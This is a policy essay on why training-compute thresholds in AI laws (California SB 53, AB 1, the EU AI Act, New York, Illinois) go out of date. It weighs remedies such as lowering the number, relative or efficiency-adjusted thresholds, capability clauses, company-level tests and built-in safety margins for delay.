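The tests in the scheme can also go stale. Saturation matters little when the pass mark is fixed, but leaked tasks make misses seem to happen earlier than they do. If leaks raise a model's score as much as doubling its compute would, then at a catch-up rate of 10, the estimated date of the first miss is almost four months too early.

To detect leaks, the team can keep some tasks secret and write a few new ones of similar difficulty for each review. If a model does much better on the old tasks than on the new ones, its pass should not count. When the team has to replace a test, it should run both the old and new versions on the same set of older and newer models to find the equivalent pass mark. The team therefore needs lasting access to older models, which is easy with open weights but requires an agreement for closed models that companies retire.

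A scale that combines many tests is less vulnerable to the failure of any one of them. Ho and colleagues found that their combined scale explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the length of task that models could complete, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 single tests with enough data. But they warn that the scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them. A combined scale can help detect when a test has gone wrong, but the score that counts as dangerous still has to be set using a test of the dangerous capability.

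Negative results also go out of date. A model that failed a hacking test in January may pass in December with better agent software and a larger token budget, even without further training. The register should give each negative result an expiry date, perhaps a year after the test, and the team should retest the most capable open-weight models below the threshold whenever agent software improves substantially. Otherwise the team will underestimate the miss rate, and the error will grow as the results age.

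### Would a regulator with these tests still need a proxy?

If a regulator can test dozens of models for dangerous capability, it seems simpler to regulate the models that fail than to use a compute threshold. This objection is strong for finished models, particularly in hacking, where tests are quick to grade.

But a test comes too late for duties that should apply before or during training. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows one to three weeks before pre-training begins that a model will exceed a compute threshold. There is no model to test at that point, so Heim and Koessler wanted a first filter that regulators can measure early.

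Monitoring also requires less testing than enforcement. The team can test a sample of models to estimate how often a threshold fails. To apply a law based on tests, the state would need a defensible result for every model, including the thousands of small ones that nobody suspects, and a way to settle disputes about each result. In biology, a convincing result might take a trial with hundreds of participants. Developers would also find it harder to know whether the law applied to them. The California Department of Technology must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the decision is and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability test does badly on the first criterion and often on the other two.

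The register gives a rough measure of how useful the proxy still is. If the regulator can run ten thorough tests, testing the ten models above the threshold finds eight dangerous ones, 3.3 times as many as the average of 2.4 it would find by testing ten of the 50 at random. If that ratio fell to about 1, models above the threshold would be no more likely to be dangerous than the others. The objection would then be right, at least for deciding which finished models to test, and the regulator would do better to choose them in some other way.

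## What can lawmakers do about a stale threshold?

Lawmakers can change the number, let it adjust automatically, or stop relying on training compute alone. The right choice depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to catch models above a fixed level of danger has to fall over time, while one meant to catch only the most advanced models may have to rise. A legislature cannot tell whether an amendment improves its threshold until it has chosen between these purposes.

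### Lowering or raising the number

California may soon lower its threshold. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), a commentary on the bill, AB 1 would lower the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations is attractive because it is simple. Developers would count operations as before, and those that sell in Europe already have to compare their totals with that number. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, the lower threshold would cover GPT-5, which the present one misses. It would still miss Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about half of 10^25 operations or less.

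A lower threshold means supervising more models, some of them harmless. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26, so the lower threshold would cover roughly twice as many models.

A single tenfold cut also goes stale, after about two years at a catch-up rate of 3 or one year at a rate of 10. The 10^26 figure is already more than three years old, so even at the slower rate, lowering it to 10^25 would not restore the level of capability it marked in 2023.

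Raising the threshold keeps regulators' attention on a few leading models. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft recommends that governments test "frontier-defining" models before release, because these models may have new capabilities whose risks nobody understands well. If a regulator has the staff to examine only 15 models a year thoroughly, a threshold that captures 100 does little to help it choose which ones. Orrick likewise treats California's annual review as a way to prevent scope creep.

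But raising the threshold exempts more models from the rules without making them any safer. Transformer's late-2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposed a safeguard. Regulators would set the threshold between GPT-4 and the expected size of GPT-5, test every model above it, and raise it again only if the tests found nothing dangerous. By 2026, companies were restricting models because of their hacking ability, so the condition for raising the threshold again no longer holds for hacking.

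A legislature can serve both purposes by setting two thresholds. It could require developers to report models above a low threshold, which falls over time, and reserve government testing for models above a high one, which rises. This makes the law longer and gives officials two numbers to keep up to date.

### Thresholds that move automatically

A relative threshold depends on the largest training run so far. For example, a law could apply to every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a rule would capture 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, whereas the number above a fixed threshold grows faster every year. A relative threshold is therefore the best of these remedies for a regulator that has a steady budget and is concerned only with frontier models.

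A weakness of the rule is that one company's training run sets the threshold for everyone. If the largest run rose from 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26, even if the new model was wastefully trained and no better than its rivals. The law would immediately stop covering models trained with amounts of compute between the old and new thresholds. Companies also keep their training compute secret, so a smaller developer could not work out whether the law applied to it. The regulator could solve that problem by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing the threshold each January.

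A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger should fall as the compute needed to reach that level falls, but a relative threshold rises with the largest training runs. If those runs grow fourfold a year and the catch-up rate is 10, so that a given capability takes a tenth as much compute each year, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed grows fortyfold every year.

An efficiency-adjusted threshold falls instead. If T0 is the original threshold and E(t) is the measured gain in training efficiency after t years, the new threshold is

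T(t) = T0 / E(t)

Under this approach, the regulator makes one estimate of efficiency for the whole industry and publishes it, while developers go on counting raw operations. If the law used effective compute instead, each developer would have to calculate its own efficiency. The drawback of a single estimate is that it requires a yearly programme of measurement.

But estimates of the rate vary widely. If the 2023 figure fell by a factor of 10 each year, a run at the threshold in December 2026 would cost about $55,000 at Heim and Koessler's price, which many university departments could afford. If it fell by a factor of 3 each year, the run would cost about $2.3 million. Any developer near the threshold would have a reason to challenge the estimate in court. A legislature could limit the damage from a bad estimate by letting the regulator lower the threshold by no more than, say, a factor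 of 3 each year.

The table applies these rules to three models, using Epoch AI's compute estimates.

| Rule | Threshold in December 2026 | Grok 3 | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state laws | 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Lowered once | 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A tenth of the largest run, if that is 10^27 | 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
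| Adjusted since 2023 at a rate of 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Adjusted since 2023 at a rate of 10 | 8 × 10^22 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The relative rule would give the same result as the state laws today, and would differ from them only as the largest training run grew.

### Looking beyond the number of operations

Because a small amount of reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable, lawmakers could set a lower threshold for models with heavy post-training. Executive Order 14110 is a loose precedent, since it set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A similar law might set a threshold of 10^25 operations for models with extensive reinforcement learning. This would target the models that regulators most underestimate when they count only total operations, but regulators would need separate records for each stage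 of training.

"Heavy" post-training is hard to define usefully. If the law counted post-training as heavy only when it used at least 10 percent as much compute as pre-training, it would miss Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which improved greatly through reinforcement learning that used perhaps 2 percent as much. If the law instead counted any model that had learned to reason or use tools through reinforcement learning, the lower threshold would apply to nearly every competitive language model, and the legislature might as well lower the threshold for everybody.

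Basing duties on tested capability comes closest to regulating what lawmakers care about. Such a rule doesn't go stale when training gets cheaper, because it covers any model that reaches the capability threshold, whatever its size. Transformer objects to the cost of testing thousands of models that nobody expects to be dangerous.

As a compromise, lawmakers can keep the compute threshold and add a capability clause. Some versions of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, also covered models about as capable as one at the compute threshold. The Transformer essay calls this "a bit of a fudge" but argues that the field moves fast enough to justify it. Since nobody can test a model before training it, the clause works better if it lets officials extend the rules to a particular model after seeing test results. They would have to find the model before its developer made the weights public.

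### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to the companies that build the most powerful models, with those companies identified by a test such as annual spending on AI research and development. Some of the risk comes from how a company operates, including how well it protects its model weights and what it does with unreleased models, and rules that apply to one finished model at a time address this poorly. Under a company-level test, a company also couldn't avoid its duties by training several models that each stay just below a compute threshold.

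Legislators have already drafted rules that depend on a developer's spending. A Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* has no compute threshold and applies to any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed Californian ballot measure that would create a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined by the scale of their research and development. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), AB 1 applies to companies that train the most advanced models but reserves its strongest requirements for those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 53 bases its strongest requirements on revenue,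 so a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell can escape them, whereas AB 1's spending test would cover it.

A spending test has its own problems. Officials have to decide which salaries, chips and failed experiments count as AI research, and a company can move some of this spending to an affiliate or a contractor. The test can also burden large companies whose models are harmless, unless the law limits the duties to risky work.

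The most serious objection to regulating by company is that a dangerous model may come from a small one, and a limit in dollars goes out of date even faster than one in operations. At a catch-up rate of 10, the operations needed for a capability fall tenfold in a year, and the price of each operation falls by about 28 percent if chips keep improving at the pace Heim and Koessler report. Together these cut the cost of the final training run by a factor of about 14, so a model that needed $70 million in computing would need $5 million a year later. Total research spending falls more slowly because it includes staff and experiments, but a follower can skip many of the leader's experiments. Regulation by company therefore suits a legislature concerned with the frontier, but covering other developers requires a second rule.

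### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed combining a lower compute threshold with a test of company size. According to 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026), the proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations and companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Constantin's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026) describes the policy frameworks that the company published.

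A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October, and critics attacked it from two sides. AI safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). David Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

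Sacks expanded on this at the end of November. According to EconoTimes, he argued that large laboratories can absorb the cost of safety rules more easily than small developers, so a low threshold could help the incumbents. If compliance costs $1 million per model, then at Heim and Koessler's prices it adds 14 percent to the computing cost of a run of 10^25 operations, but only 0.14 percent to that of a run of 10^27.

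The strength of this objection depends on whether a developer must meet both the compute and company tests or only one. 新浪科技's account lists them as alternatives, but Sam McCandlish's description of the proposal in December implies that a developer has to meet both. If either is enough, Sacks has a good point, because a start-up could cross the threshold with about $7 million of computing. If both are required, that start-up is exempt until it earns or spends hundreds of millions of dollars. But more companies will still pass a fixed revenue figure as the industry grows, which may be what Sacks meant by "eventually". Legislators could address this by raising the revenue figure over time while leaving the compute threshold low.

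The right threshold also depends on the duty it triggers. Publishing a safety plan costs a small company much less than hosting a government evaluator, so a legislature can set a lower threshold for the first duty than for the second. The laws in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on transparency, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

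Transformer's essay defends compute thresholds as a way to protect start-ups, the same concern that Sacks raises against this one. If every new model needed testing, it argues, only the biggest companies could afford to comply, whereas a compute threshold exempts nearly everyone else. But the essay assumes that the threshold slowly rises, so that only a handful of the largest developers have to comply. Its argument supports having a compute threshold but doesn't particularly support lowering it to 10^25. Under Anthropic's proposal, the company test, rather than the compute threshold, would protect start-ups.

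Even if Sacks is right that leading models take around 10^27 operations to train, a model trained with 10^25 may still be dangerous. At a catch-up rate of 10 per year, a developer using 10^25 operations in late 2026 can match the capability that would have required 10^27 two years earlier. A legislature worried about dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability could accept Sacks's figures and still choose the lower threshold, if it can keep the burden on small firms light.

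### Who can change the number

| Jurisdiction | Who decides | Procedure | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, the threshold itself | European Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block | No |
| EU, a single model | European Commission | Designation, on its own initiative or after an expert alert | Not known to have been |
| California | Legislature | New act, informed by a yearly recommendation | No; first recommendation due by 1 January 2027 |
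| New York and Illinois | Legislatures | New act | No; both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European procedure is, in theory, the fastest. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. A change could therefore take effect within a year of the Commission starting work on it.

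Designation is more precise, because it affects only one model. Besides size and test results, the Commission considers criteria such as the model's training data and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can designate a model without estimating the catch-up rate, but only if officials or the scientific panel notice the model.

California's legislature gave the California Department of Technology an advisory role. Besides the criteria about clarity and outside verification, the department must consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and governments, as well as similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. If Congress adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with it as far as the purposes of the Californian act allow. Congress could therefore set California's threshold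 indirectly. The federal proposals in circulation use different numbers, with 10^26 in the bipartisan House draft and 10^25 in Anthropic's proposal.

None of the criteria specifically covers the number of dangerous models that fall below the threshold, although the department must assess recent evidence relevant to the act. As of August 2026, State of California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of required reports, listed yearly deadlines up to 2039 but no completed report. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 before the first deadline, so the first serious attempt to change the threshold has bypassed the procedure that the legislature created for changing it.

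California has twice considered a quicker method, which is to delegate updates to the executive branch. LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* records that SB 1047 would have had the Government Operations Agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power until legislators removed it. Yet *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor had commissioned from outside experts, advised that thresholds be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification", as quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*. The case against delegation is that unelected officials would decide which companies the law binds, and that the rules could change while a company was partway through a long training run.

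New York and Illinois wrote the threshold into their statutes, so changing it generally takes another act. Legislators can revise definitions within months, as New York's did in March 2026, though that revision narrowed the act. If California moves to 10^25 and the other two states do not, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations will be a frontier model in California but not in New York or Illinois. Reason Foundation warns of such a patchwork and wants the states to follow common national and international standards.

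### Allowing for delay

Since no procedure is instant, a regulator who wants to avoid misses needs a safety margin. If dangerous capability now takes D operations, the catch-up rate is r and the number will stay in force for L years, the threshold has to start at

T = D / r^L

The delay L runs from the date of the evidence to the day a later amendment replaces the number. In California, a recommendation takes about a year to become law, and the resulting number would then stand for at least another year, so L is two years at best. If the danger level falls threefold each year, a two-year delay means the threshold must start at one-ninth of that level.

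| Delay | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times lower | 3.2 times lower | 5.5 times lower |
| 1 year | 3 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 100 times | 900 times |
| 3 years | 27 times | 1,000 times | 27,000 times |

If danger began at exactly 10^26 operations today and the computing needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, lawmakers would have to set the threshold at 10^24 to allow for a two-year delay in updating it. The law would at first apply to harmless models that cost as little as $700,000 in computing. A slow procedure therefore leads to over-capture, which is greatest just after each update.

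Guessing the rate too low or too high does harm. If a regulator plans for efficiency to grow threefold a year and it actually grows tenfold, the ninefold margin meant to last two years runs out after about 11 months, and the threshold can miss dangerous models for the remaining 13. If the regulator plans for tenfold growth and the true rate is threefold, an elevenfold margin is left after two years, and the law has burdened many developers unnecessarily. The Reason Foundation article uses a much slower rate, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, at which a margin of less than threefold would last two years. Recent estimates for language models are mostly well above that rate.

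Shortening the delay helps more than refining the estimate. At a rate of 10 per year, reducing the delay L from two years to six months reduces the necessary margin from 100 to about 3. People who worry that a low threshold will burden small companies therefore have a reason to want faster updates, although an agency that can update the threshold quickly could also lower it.

Lawmakers could also write future reductions into the law. A statute could set the threshold at 10^25 operations for 2027, 3 × 10^24 for 2028 and 10^24 for 2029, and let an agency suspend the next reduction if tests show that models in that range are harmless. Developers would know the thresholds years ahead, and the reductions would take effect even if lawmakers and the agency did nothing. The schedule would still rest on a forecast, so a sudden improvement in training methods could make it out of date.

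### When dangerous training needs no monitored hardware

Lawmakers who use a compute threshold to guard against a fixed danger have to keep lowering it, and this works only up to a point. Barnett describes this limit for an international agreement that would ban training above a certain amount of compute and require large groups of AI chips, but not small ones, to be kept in monitored data centres. Lowering the threshold stops helping once someone can train a dangerous model on unmonitored hardware.

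The catch-up rate gives a rough idea of when that might happen. The table shows how long it would be before a year of training on fixed hardware, running at a third of its top speed, could produce a model that matches one that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

| Hardware | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Nvidia H100 chips | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |
| One RTX 4090 gaming card | 9.3 years | 4.5 years | 3.0 years |

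The second row is much more speculative than the first. It assumes that efficiency improves almost 30,000-fold, though any given ability may require some minimum amount of computation. A gaming card also has too little memory to train a large model, whereas a hundred linked chips have enough, and many organisations can afford them.

Better distributed training would bring the date forward by letting a developer combine several clusters that are each too small to monitor. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces. Each of these measures would affect more ordinary computing than the one before, and a skilled opponent might evade the traffic checks.

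The alternative is to slow the improvement in methods. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would require some restrictions on research. Governments could check compliance by tracking and interviewing researchers, which is easier while relatively few people can advance the frontier. If AI systems take over the research, watching those people will achieve much less. Governments could later fix many other failures, such as poor monitoring of chips, but Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

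A threshold can lose its value even earlier if someone trains a dangerous model before the limit applies. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive, and no inspector could confirm that every copy had been deleted.
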